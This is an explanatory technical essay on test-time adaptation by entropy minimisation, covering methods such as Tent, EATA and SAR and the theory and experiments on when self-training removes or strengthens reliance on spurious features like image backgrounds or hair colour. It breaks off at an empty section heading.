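# Subgroup error and spurious features when models adapt by maximising their own confidence

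## Adapting a trained model by making it more certain

Test-time adaptation updates a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, on the same unlabelled data that it has to classify. A common method is entropy minimisation, in which each update pushes the model's predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, making it more certain of the predictions it already favoured. On data unlike the training data, this often lowers the average error rate, but it can raise the error rate for some subgroups. For example, a classifier may have learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the lake behind them. Entropy minimisation can make it rely more on the lake and so misclassify more of the few waterbirds pictured without one. Under other conditions, the same update makes it rely less on the lake.

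Trained models need adapting because the data they receive in use rarely match their training data. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving model trained on images of clear daylight and then used in snow, fog and glare. A change of camera can also harm performance. Any such difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use is called a dataset shift. The source model is the model at the end of training on labelled data, and the target data are the unlabelled data it then receives.

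*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) points out that a deployed model has to give answers before anybody can collect and label target data, so it can't be trained on that data first. Going back to the original training data may not work either. Developers sometimes release a model without its data, for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and reprocessing a large training set during use can take too much computation. Adaptation then has to use only the model itself and the inputs as they arrive.

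### Confidence as a stand-in for correctness

Something has to take the place of the missing labels, and Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, uses the model's own uncertainty. If a prediction gives probability p(c) to each class c, its Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the classes and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. A two-class prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693 for an even split. A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.325 nats, and complete certainty has zero. Minimising entropy therefore moves the first prediction towards the second. The formula contains no true label, which makes it usable in deployment and also makes it risky: if the image really belonged to the second class, going from 0.6 to 0.9 would lower the entropy by exactly the same amount while making the mistake worse.

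The method assumes that a well-adapted model is a confident one. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for the assumption in CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes with artificial corruptions such as noise. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. Adaptation lowered both for most of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, but the two changes were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

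Making a prediction more confident cannot correct it if the predicted class stays the same. The gain in accuracy has to come from the parameters that all images share. An update that makes many correct predictions more confident also changes borderline predictions, and some of those switch to the right class. Minimising entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. In Tent, Wang and colleagues avoid this by optimising a whole batch of predictions over shared parameters. This sharing also means that the common kinds of image in a batch strongly affect predictions for the rare kinds.

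### Tent, step by step

Tent works through a network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes an internal feature x, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

In the source model all four numbers come from training. Tent replaces the first two and adjusts the last two, as follows.

1. Before adaptation starts, Tent discards the stored means and standard deviations and freezes every parameter except the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the total.
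2. A batch of target images arrives (64 at a time in the experiments on ImageNet, a large photograph collection). As the batch passes through the network, each normalisation layer computes μ and σ afresh from that batch. These are the batch statistics.
3. The network gives its predictions for the batch.
4. Tent computes the entropy of those predictions and takes one gradient step on γ and β to reduce it.
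5. The next batch arrives, and the cycle repeats with the new γ and β.

By default, the gradient step comes after the predictions, so it helps only later batches. Running the batch through the network again after the update lets that batch benefit too, but takes more computation. The method updates only scales and shifts because the model's parameters are the only information about the training data still available. When Wang and colleagues let the entropy step change all the parameters, the adapted model never outperformed the source model.

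Steps 2 and 4 are separate changes, and it is easy to credit one with the work of the other. Wang and colleagues measured them separately on CIFAR-100-C and its ten-class sibling CIFAR-10-C, at the heaviest level of corruption:

| Error rate (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| New batch statistics only | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| New batch statistics and pseudo-labels | 15.7 | 41.2 |
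| New batch statistics and entropy step (Tent) | 14.3 | 37.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the new statistics account for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points that Tent gained, and the entropy step accounts for the other 3.0. On CIFAR-100-C, the new statistics account for 24.6 points and the entropy step for 5.3. So when Tent helps or hurts some group of images, we can't attribute the effect to making the model more certain unless the new statistics were also tested alone.

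Batch statistics are also unreliable when the batch is unrepresentative. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on ImageNet pictures with severe artificial noise. It reached 28.7% accuracy with ordinary batches and 0.1% when the images came one at a time. They identify batch normalisation as a main obstacle to stable adaptation, along with small batches, mixed shifts and uneven class frequencies, which bias its estimates. Some networks instead use group or layer normalisation, which does not depend on the rest of the batch, so adapting them involves only the entropy step. Adaptation is steadier in these networks, but it can still collapse, with the model assigning every image to the same class.

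### Pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labelling is an older technique with much the same effect. It treats the model's top prediction as the true label and trains on it with the ordinary supervised loss. For the image with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the pseudo-label is the first class and the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.511. Lowering that loss raises the 0.6, just as the entropy step does. Replacing the hard label with the model's own probabilities turns this loss into the entropy, −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4. With two classes, both methods make the model more confident in whichever class it already predicts, even if that prediction is wrong.

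Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation differ in how much weight they give each image. Let p be the probability of the predicted class and z = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. A small gradient step raises z in proportion to 1 − p under pseudo-labelling, and in proportion to p(1 − p)z under entropy minimisation. At p = 0.6 these factors are 0.40 and 0.10; at p = 0.9 they are 0.10 and 0.20. Plain pseudo-labelling thus gives the most weight to the least confident predictions, which is a good reason to accept only those above a confidence threshold, as Wang and colleagues did in their comparison. Entropy minimisation gives almost no weight to predictions near p = 0.5 and the most to those around p = 0.82. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Goyal and colleagues that unifies the two methods by deriving the unlabelled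 objective from the source model's training loss.

### Three kinds of shift

How well this adaptation works depends on how the data has changed since training. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a driving model goes from clear weather into fog. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks as it did before. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on balanced numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used in a region where the disease is common.

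A third possibility is that a spurious correlation changes. A core feature, such as the shape of a bird, correlates with the label both in training and in use, while a spurious feature does so only in training. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes an archive of skin photographs that models learn to classify as benign or malignant. Coloured patches appear on the patient's skin in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images and in none of the 2,513 malignant ones. A model can therefore get nearly half the benign cases right just by detecting the patch. The danger is that it will classify a cancer as benign when the patient also has a patch, a combination absent from the training data.

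Research on adaptation has concentrated on covariate shift, and Maharana and colleagues confine their survey to it. That focus matters here because the usual argument for entropy minimisation applies much better to fog, which tends to make a model less sure, than to a patch in the wrong place, which may leave the model completely sure and wrong.

In the original experiments, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when Wang and colleagues moved a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and it brought no improvement on two test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the original data collection. Many later methods nonetheless build on entropy minimisation, and most add safeguards, such as learning only from low-entropy images or encouraging a varied mix of predicted classes. In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues judge that entropy minimisation takes little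 computation and suits modest covariate shifts, provided that the source model's confidence still indicates its accuracy on the target data reasonably well. They warn that under severe shift or label shift it can reinforce confident mistakes or collapse. Theoretical guarantees exist only for particular objectives and data streams.

### Waterbirds, and what an average hides

Waterbirds is the standard test bed for spurious features. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of ocean, lake or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background is a spurious feature and the bird is the core feature.

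Combining class and background gives four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes in the training set. The accuracies in the last column are invented for a calculation.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 99% |

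A model with these accuracies would be right on about 4,679 of 4,795 images, an average of 97.6%, while getting most waterbirds on land wrong. A model that looked only at the background would get all 240 mismatched images wrong and still average 95.0%. Researchers usually address this by reporting worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 40% for the first model and zero for the second. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the equivalent worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group. The invented figures are plausible, since the 2019 paper reports an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for a conventionally trained network.

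In the test set, unlike the training set, Sagawa and colleagues divided each class equally between the two backgrounds, partly so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. The background therefore carries no information about the class in the test set, whereas 85% of the training images with a water background show a waterbird. A model that used only the background would have an unweighted test accuracy of 50%. However, Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their shares of the training set when they report an average, which raises the same model's accuracy to 95%. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are comparable only if they use the same weighting.

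Groups can also be demographic, in which case the concern is usually decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out two criteria that recur in work on fairness. Demographic parity requires the share of people who receive a positive decision to be the same in every demographic group. Equalised odds requires that share to be the same across groups for people with the same true outcome, so both true-positive and false-positive rates must match. An operator who knows group membership can check demographic parity on unlabelled target data, but also needs the true outcomes to check equalised odds.

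## When certainty training removes a spurious feature and when it strengthens it

Suppose a bird classifier relies mostly on the bird and partly on the background, and each kind of bird in the target data appears equally often on land and on water. Entropy minimisation can then drive the weight on the background to zero, even though its loss has no term for the background. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved this for a linear classifier in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. They use "self-training" to mean updating a model on its own predictions, which includes both entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling. They also identified two situations in which entropy minimisation makes the model rely more on the background.

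### A signal score with noise added

In their model every input has a core part x₁ and a spurious part x₂, and there are two equally common classes, −1 and +1. The classifier computes a score

t = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and predicts the class from its sign. The further t lies from zero, the more confident the prediction. In the source data, x₂ goes with the label. In the target data it has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and is independent of both the label and x₁. There the spurious part of the score is just random noise on top of a signal score, m = w₁·x₁. The standard deviation of that noise is the spurious spread, s, which is zero only when the classifier ignores the spurious feature.

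To simplify the proofs, Chen and colleagues replace the entropy with exp(−|t|), where t is the score. This loss equals 1 at a score of zero and 0.050 at a score of 3 or −3. Like entropy, it depends only on the size of the score, not on whether its sign is right. The true entropy is 0.69 nats at zero and falls somewhat more slowly at high scores. But when they trained a small network with the simpler loss, it had the same effect as entropy, and the true entropy fell too.

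The procedure starts from the source model's weights. It repeatedly takes a gradient step to lower the average loss on the target data, then rescales the weight vector to length 1. Without the rescaling, doubling every weight would lower the loss but leave the predictions unchanged. Pseudo-labelling produces the same sequence of weights if the model relabels the data after every gradient step. Unlike Tent, this procedure changes every weight.

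### Why the spurious weight shrinks

An image with a signal score of 3 has a loss of 0.050 if the background contributes nothing. If the background adds 1 to the score half the time and subtracts 1 the other half, the average loss is (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²)/2, or 0.077. Subtracting 1 raises the loss more than adding 1 lowers it, because the loss curve flattens as the score grows. By Jensen's inequality, noise raises the average on any convex stretch of a curve. For this image, gradient descent therefore lowers the loss by reducing the weight on the background, which reduces the noise.

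The argument reverses at zero, where the loss has a peak, although it is convex on either side. An image with a signal score of 0 has a loss of 1 without the background and 0.368 with a background contribution of plus or minus 1, so training on such images increases the spurious weight. At a spurious spread of 1, the effect changes direction at signal scores of about plus or minus 1.3. The outcome therefore depends on how many target images have scores farther from zero than that, and on how strongly each image affects the weight.

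Chen and colleagues make two main assumptions so that the images beyond the turning point prevail:

- The core features form well-separated, smooth clusters. Seen from any direction, each cluster has a single peak and is neither too wide nor too narrow, and some classifier that uses only the core features achieves a low average loss.
- The source model is already decent. It has a low average loss on the target data, the length of its signal weights is at least ½, and its spurious spread is small. The constant they suggest caps s at about 0.17.

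Under these conditions, small enough steps bring the weight on the spurious features below any chosen level ε (Theorem 3.1), and the number of steps grows only with log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the result holds with high probability if the number of unlabelled examples grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the remaining weight takes up to sixteen times as many examples. The proof shows that each step shrinks the spurious weights and leaves the starting conditions intact for the next step. The theorem does not bound the final error, but a second result does for a simpler case with one core feature and a Gaussian cluster for each class, where the procedure converges to the best possible linear classifier.

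"Decently accurate" is a demanding condition. If all variances in the Gaussian case equal 1, the proof requires an initial error rate of at most about 0.6% on the target data. The general theorem is stricter. For clusters shaped like a standard Gaussian, its constants require the cluster centres to be nearly thirty standard deviations from the decision boundary. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the method works well outside them. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with two core and two spurious features, entropy minimisation raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5%, the best achievable, and reduced the two spurious weights from 0.33 to zero.

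### When the spurious weight grows

The simplest failure occurs when the model has no usable signal, meaning w₁ is zero. Every score then consists of noise, so a larger spurious weight moves all the scores away from zero and lowers the loss. A source model this bad would do no better than chance on the target data, so an operator might well notice the problem.

A model's uncertainty on a minority of images is harder to notice when it is very confident on the majority, because it can still be accurate overall. The table gives the expected loss for images with signal score m at spurious spreads of 0.5 and 1. The last column assumes that all other images have no signal, and gives the share of no-signal images above which the larger spread has the lower average loss.

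| Signal score m | Loss at s = 0.5 | Loss at s = 1 | Change | Share without signal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.699 | 0.523 | −0.176 | – |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.204 | +0.051 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | +0.025 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.0028 | 0.0041 | +0.0013 | 0.7% |

If the majority is at m = 3, one image without signal outweighs about seven majority images, and the update increases the spurious weight once about 12% of images lack signal. At m = 6, one such image outweighs about 138, and the update does so once about 0.7% lack signal. The model is then still right on about 99.6% of the target images, since it guesses on the 0.7% and makes almost no mistakes elsewhere. High accuracy and low average entropy therefore don't by themselves prevent the update from strengthening the spurious feature.

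A confident majority offers so little resistance because its loss is already close to zero. Both the loss and its slope shrink in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, so raising m from 3 to 6 divides them by about 20. Changing the amount of noise in the score would therefore hardly change the loss of these images. The strongest resistance comes from moderately confident images, such as those at m = 2. This is why Chen and colleagues' smoothness assumption matters. It rules out data that consist of one extremely confident clump and one uncertain clump with nothing in between.

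The calculation holds m fixed. In the full procedure the signal weights can grow too, and the rescaling then takes weight away from the spurious feature. The percentages therefore describe the pressure on the spurious weight and don't predict its final value. If the spurious weight does grow, predictions for the images without signal become more confident while depending entirely on the background.

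### The experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks with two kinds of image. The first was MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, which they coloured to make shape the core feature and colour the spurious one. In the ten-class version, each source image had a colour from its digit's own range with probability 0.95 and a random colour otherwise, while all target images had random colours. They trained a three-layer network on about 20,000 labelled source images, then minimised entropy on about 30,000 unlabelled target images for 300 passes and measured accuracy on separate target images.

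The second was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with gender as the label and hair colour as the spurious feature. The source data had 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond, so hair colour predicted gender perfectly. The target data had about 57,000 unlabelled photographs, with the same correlation between hair colour and gender as in CelebA as a whole. During adaptation the network also continued to train on the labelled source images, which a method like Tent cannot do.

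| Overall accuracy on target data | Source model | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81% | 88% |
| Coloured MNIST, two classes | 94% | 96% |
| Coloured MNIST, ten classes, source correlation 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Coloured MNIST, ten classes, source correlation 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

The last two rows differ by only two percentage points in the source correlation, yet one shows a gain of nine points and the other a loss of five. Raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.97 cuts the number of randomly coloured training images from about 1,000 to about 600, and the network learns not to rely on colour from these images. The weaker network still scored 98% on held-out source data, so a conventional test before deployment would not have revealed the risk.

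In the two-class version, Chen and colleagues also checked the mechanism by giving each test digit a thousand random colours and recording the average and spread of the network's scores before and after self-training. For 9,251 of 10,000 digits, the change matched the theory. The average kept its sign and moved further from zero, and the scores varied less with colour. Self-training corrected 349 predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong. Some of those 86 had been right only because the colour happened to compensate for a misread shape, so they became wrong when colour mattered less. Removing a spurious feature can therefore make some predictions wrong even when it works as intended.

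The table gives only overall accuracies. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) reports that blond men make up just over 0.8% of the images in CelebA. If the adapted network had misclassified every blond man in the target data, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Accuracy for that group could therefore have fallen even as overall accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, so worst-group accuracy must be measured separately.

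### How accurate the start has to be

Later theory shows that no single threshold for the source model's accuracy applies, although the coloured digits might suggest one between 72% and 82%. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, studied a similar linear model in which the spurious features predict the label perfectly in the source data and are pure noise in the target. They object that Chen and colleagues assume a source model that puts little weight on spurious features, when a model trained on a strong spurious correlation will put a lot of weight on them.

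Garg and colleagues found that the outcome depends on two properties of the target data: the signal margin γ, which is the distance of each class from the decision boundary along the core feature, and the standard deviation σ of each spurious feature. When γ is less than half of σ, and σ is at least 1, self-training leads to accuracy near 50%, which is chance level. When γ is at least as large as σ, it leads to near-perfect accuracy. With 20 spurious features and γ and σ both equal to 1, their formula gives the source model an accuracy of only about 59%, yet self-training still succeeds, whereas in the coloured-digit experiment it failed from a starting accuracy of 72%.

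The difference makes sense if we ask which feature leads more easily to confident predictions. When the core feature places the target images further from the boundary than the spurious features do, training can move even a model with poor initial weights towards the core feature. When the spurious features have the larger spread, the initial weights matter much more. Accuracy on the target data is only a rough guide to either condition, and an operator without labels cannot measure it.

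One remedy is to improve the features before self-training. Garg and colleagues first trained networks by contrastive learning, which needs no labels and teaches a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly. In their linear model, this strengthens the core feature relative to the spurious one but doesn't remove the spurious one. Self-training can then remove the remaining reliance on it. Across eight datasets with various shifts, average target accuracy was 48.9% for the source model, 57.0% with self-training alone, 62.4% with contrastive learning alone and 67.6% with both. These are also overall accuracies, and the self-training method used here kept the labelled source data.

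Without a spurious feature, the initial model has to meet weaker conditions. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) proves that a linear classifier improves quickly when trained on its own labels if its initial error is below a fixed constant. On corrupted images, an accurate initial model can leave little room for improvement. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that Tent helped most on the noisiest versions of CIFAR-10. On a few mild corruptions where the source model was already accurate, Tent's entropy step caused slightly more harm than using new batch statistics alone.

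Repetition can also undo an early gain. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed linear regression in which each new model learns only from the previous model's predictions. The error first falls as noise is removed, then rises as the real signal erodes. Weights shrink more slowly in directions where the inputs vary more. With twice as many features as examples, a direction with variance 25 keeps about 96% of its weight in each round, and one with variance 1 keeps half. The analysis includes no spurious feature, but the shrinkage doesn't depend on the true label, so a strongly varying background would presumably outlast a faint core feature.

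### Beyond linear models

Chen and colleagues' proofs do not cover networks, although the networks they tested behaved much as the linear theory predicts. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives a guarantee for deep networks, assuming that the images of each class are well connected, so that small changes lead from any part of the class to more of it. The guarantee also requires a training penalty on predictions that differ between slightly altered versions of the same image. Garg and colleagues object that such analyses describe the best solution to the training objective but leave out the path by which the updates reach it. The path matters because even in the linear model the loss has several bad local minima that use the spurious feature, and the starting point determines whether the model reaches one of them.

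Garg and colleagues also ran their simplified problem with deep networks. When self-training changed only the final layer, the linear results held. When it changed the whole network, accuracy could drop by more than 10% compared with contrastive learning alone, because the network fitted confident but wrong pseudo-labels and relied more on the spurious feature. Randomly altering the training images, a common practice, helped prevent this.

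A more general approach is to assume that the unlabelled loss points in a useful direction. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, which analyses how quickly a model recovers after a shift. Write ψ for the unlabelled loss and ℓ for the true loss. Their assumption is

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

for some positive α and an error allowance ζ, at all parameter settings near the source model. Apart from the allowance, a step that lowers the unlabelled loss must also lower the true one. The theory isn't limited to linear models, but it takes for granted what Chen and colleagues set out to prove, and a confident majority beside an uncertain minority is a case where it can fail. Zhou and colleagues also define recovery relative to the nearby model with the lowest unlabelled loss. If that model uses the background, a full recovery in their sense leaves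 the background in use.

Experiments confirm that low entropy does not determine which solution a network has found. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an entropy-based method called DeYO five times on blurred ImageNet pictures, changing only the random seed. Final entropy ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. The shift was blur and the images arrived one at a time, so the result does not measure reliance on a spurious feature. But it means that operators cannot use entropy to choose between adapted models.

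### Target data that keep part of the correlation

Independence in the target data is perhaps the most fragile premise, and a small calculation shows what happens without it. Suppose the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1 and matches the label in a share q of target images, and that the signal score is m in the direction of the correct class. With a weight v on the spurious feature, and v smaller than m, the average loss is

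e⁻ᵐ [q e⁻ᵛ + (1 − q) eᵛ]

which is lowest at v = ½ log(q/(1 − q)). At q = 0.5 the best weight is zero, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem. At q = 0.6 it is 0.20, and at q = 0.95 it is 1.47. Target data that only weaken a correlation thus leave the model with some spurious weight, even when every image has a strong and correct signal. If q is below 0.5, the best weight is negative, and the model learns to use the feature the other way round.

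In the CelebA experiment, the source data contained only blond men and non-blond women, but blond men are rare in CelebA as a whole, so the correlation in the target data probably ran the opposite way. Some of the improvement from 81% to 88% may have come from learning to associate blond hair with women rather than to ignore hair colour. The coloured digits are a cleaner test of the theorem because their target colours were random.

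*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) reports a less favourable result on a similar hair colour and gender task. Hair colour matched gender perfectly in the labelled data, but the unlabelled data included blond men and non-blond women. The source models labelled many of these people by their hair colour. Training on those wrong labels suppressed every feature except hair colour and made the models worse. So unlabelled examples that contradict a spurious correlation help only if the model already gets enough of them right. The outcomes of the two experiments most likely differed because these models relied more heavily on hair colour at the start, though the training methods also differed.

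How much the minority group's share differs between datasets also matters. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels, where this share can differ between the labelled, unlabelled and test data. Spurious correlations have no effect on the error when all three shares are equal, even if the minority is small.

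Chen and colleagues recommend that, when labelling is impractical, developers collect large and diverse unlabelled datasets and self-train on them to reduce bias. They give the example of a dataset for predicting reoffending in which race correlates with the outcome only because of how the sample was selected. Self-training on unlabelled records from the whole population could then correct the model. Their results support this where the wider data break the correlation and the source model can already use the core features on most of the examples that break it. Size alone is not enough, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the update's direction, but that direction may still be towards the spurious feature.

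Unlabelled data cannot always reveal whether the correlation has gone. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove that if two equally likely situations produce the same unlabelled evidence but call for different actions, any rule based on that evidence chooses wrongly at least half the time. In their numerical example, the inputs have the same distribution in both situations, but adapting lowers the expected loss from 0.56 to 0.25 in one and raises it from 0.21 to 0.53 in the other. Similarly, if the bird pictures contain every combination of bird and background equally often, the images look the same whether the task is to name the bird or the background, but the spurious feature for one task is the core feature for the other.

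## Why a confident prediction can be a harmful one to learn from

Many adaptation methods try to avoid learning from mistakes by learning only from predictions the model is sure about. They compute the entropy of each prediction, ignore predictions above a threshold, and minimise entropy on the rest. This assumes that low-entropy predictions are mostly right, so making them more certain is safe. This filtering works fairly well for noise and blur, but it can fail when the model is sure because of a spurious feature, since entropy does not show which features made a prediction confident.

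### Filtering by entropy

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, introduced an influential filtering method called EATA. They first took ImageNet pictures with moderate artificial noise, sorted them by entropy, adapted a network on only the lowest or only the highest part of the ranking, and measured its accuracy on all the pictures. Low-entropy pictures contributed more to the improvement, and including those with very high entropy could reduce accuracy, so the researchers called low-entropy pictures "reliable".

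EATA ignores every image whose entropy exceeds 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes, and gives lower-entropy images more weight among the rest. Under heavy noise, this step alone cut Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%. It also reduced computation, because only 26,694 of the 50,000 images needed a gradient.

The threshold is much stricter when there are fewer classes. With two classes it is 0.277 nats, so the predicted class needs a probability of at least about 92%. With ImageNet's thousand classes it is 2.76 nats, so a prediction split evenly among fifteen classes would pass. Niu and colleagues tried factors from 0.20 to 0.55 on ImageNet and got the best results between 0.4 and 0.5. Lower factors left too few images to learn from, and higher ones included images that produced harmful gradients.

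SAR, a later method from several of the same researchers, filters by entropy for a different reason. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues recorded the gradients of a network as it collapsed under severe noise. The gradients grew sharply and then fell almost to zero. SAR doesn't exclude images directly by gradient size, because gradient sizes vary so much between models and shifts that no single cut-off works. It limits entropy instead, which always lies between 0 and ln C, and this removes some of the images with large gradients.

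Other images have low entropy but a large gradient, and the filter cannot remove them. SAR therefore also searches for parameters where small changes barely affect the entropy, so that an occasional large step does less damage. As a last resort, it restores the original parameters if the average entropy falls very low, because a collapsed model is extremely confident.

### Which predictions move the weights

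A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, makes it possible to calculate what each image contributes. Let vᵢ be the features of an image, θᵢ the weights, and a = Σ θᵢvᵢ the logit. The probability of class +1 is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the predicted class ŷ is the sign of a. The gradient of the entropy H is the product of three factors:

- ∂H/∂p = log((1 − p)/p) = −a
- ∂p/∂a = p(1 − p)
- ∂a/∂θᵢ = vᵢ

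A gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights the opposite way:

Δθᵢ = η · ŷ · |a| p(1 − p) · vᵢ

The direction of the step is the predicted sign times the features. Each weight changes in proportion to its feature's value in the image, whether that feature is core or spurious. The factor |a|p(1 − p), the same weighting as in the comparison with pseudo-labelling, sets the size of the step and depends only on confidence.

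| Logit, ignoring its sign | Probability of predicted class | Entropy (nats) | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.663 | 0.118 |
| 1.54 | 82% | 0.465 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.191 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The step size is zero at a logit of zero, peaks near 1.5 (about 82% confidence) and then shrinks. For the same feature values, one image classified with 82% confidence moves the weights as much as about seven images at 99.3%, or more than eighty at 99.97%. Without a filter, the images that the model classifies with moderate confidence therefore have the most influence on the update.

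In a two-class task, EATA's threshold would remove the images at this peak, since it excludes images with logits below about 2.45. The images just above that cutoff then have the most influence, with a step size of 0.18. EATA's extra weight for low entropy hardly changes this, because with two classes it multiplies a step by at most 1.32.

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, describe the same fading for any number of classes C and call it "reward collapse". The gradient goes to zero as the top probability approaches either 1 or 1/C. They regard the loss of influence at high confidence as a defect, because they hold that more certain predictions give more reliable information, and they rescale the gradient to correct it. On corrupted ImageNet images, the rescaling alone raised accuracy from 40.0% to 43.7% with one network and from 53.1% to 54.0% with another. However,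 fading also limits the damage that a confident mistake can do. Rescaling weakens that protection, so it is worthwhile only where confident predictions are usually right.

### When a confident update is harmful

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, worked out when an update on one image makes the classes harder to tell apart. In the linear model, an update on image x changes the logit of another image x′ by

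η · ŷ · |a| p(1 − p) · v(x)·v(x′)

Now average this change over all target images that truly belong to class +1, do the same for class −1, and subtract. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average feature values of the two classes. The step size is positive, so the gap between the classes' mean logits shrinks whenever

ŷ v(x)·(μ₊ − μ₋) < 0

This is Proposition 1 of Lee and colleagues, who call an image "harmful" if it meets this condition. The condition does not include entropy. The model's confidence affects how far the gap moves but not whether it widens or narrows.

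CPR factors are features that correlate positively with the label both in training and in use, while TRAP factors do so only in training. They correspond to core and spurious features, respectively. In the target data, the class difference μ₊ − μ₋ is positive for a core feature and zero or negative for a spurious one.

Suppose a model has a weight of 2 on one core feature and 2 on one spurious feature. In the target data, the class difference is +0.4 for the core feature and −0.3 for the spurious one. The model predicts class +1 for both of these images:

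| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Spurious feature | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Probability of class +1 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.286 | 0.325 |
| Score in Proposition 1 | 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.15 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.30 |
| Change in the gap, at a learning rate of 1 | −0.027 | +0.059 |

The two predictions are almost equally confident, but learning from A harms the model and learning from B helps it. The update on A raises the spurious weight by 0.165 and the core weight by only 0.055. No entropy threshold can keep B and reject A, because A has the lower entropy, and a threshold of 0.3 nats would keep A and reject B.

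A few images like A do no lasting harm if there are enough like B. One B offsets about two As, so the gap narrows only if As make up more than about 68% of a batch of As and Bs. A filter can push a batch past that point by discarding the Bs.

The proposition covers only a linear model, whereas deep networks also change their features as they adapt. To explain why confident images in particular can be harmful, Lee and colleagues also assume that adaptation is at an early stage, when each weight still has the sign it acquired in training. Nobody can use the condition as a filter in deployment, because computing μ₊ and μ₋ requires the true labels of the target data.

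The definition of harm is also narrow, because it depends only on the gap between the class means. It doesn't measure how widely the logits spread within each class, which was the quantity that mattered in Chen and colleagues' theorem. If the spurious feature is merely unrelated to the class in the target data, its class difference is zero. Image A then scores +0.12 and counts as helpful, although the update still raises the spurious weight three times as much as the core weight.

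With a class difference of zero, an update is harmful only if the prediction goes against the core features, as when the model confidently calls a waterbird on land a landbird. With a core feature of 0.9 and a predicted sign of −1, this example scores −0.36. This case matters for Waterbirds, where each class in the test set appears equally often on both backgrounds.

### The most confident quarter of the worst group

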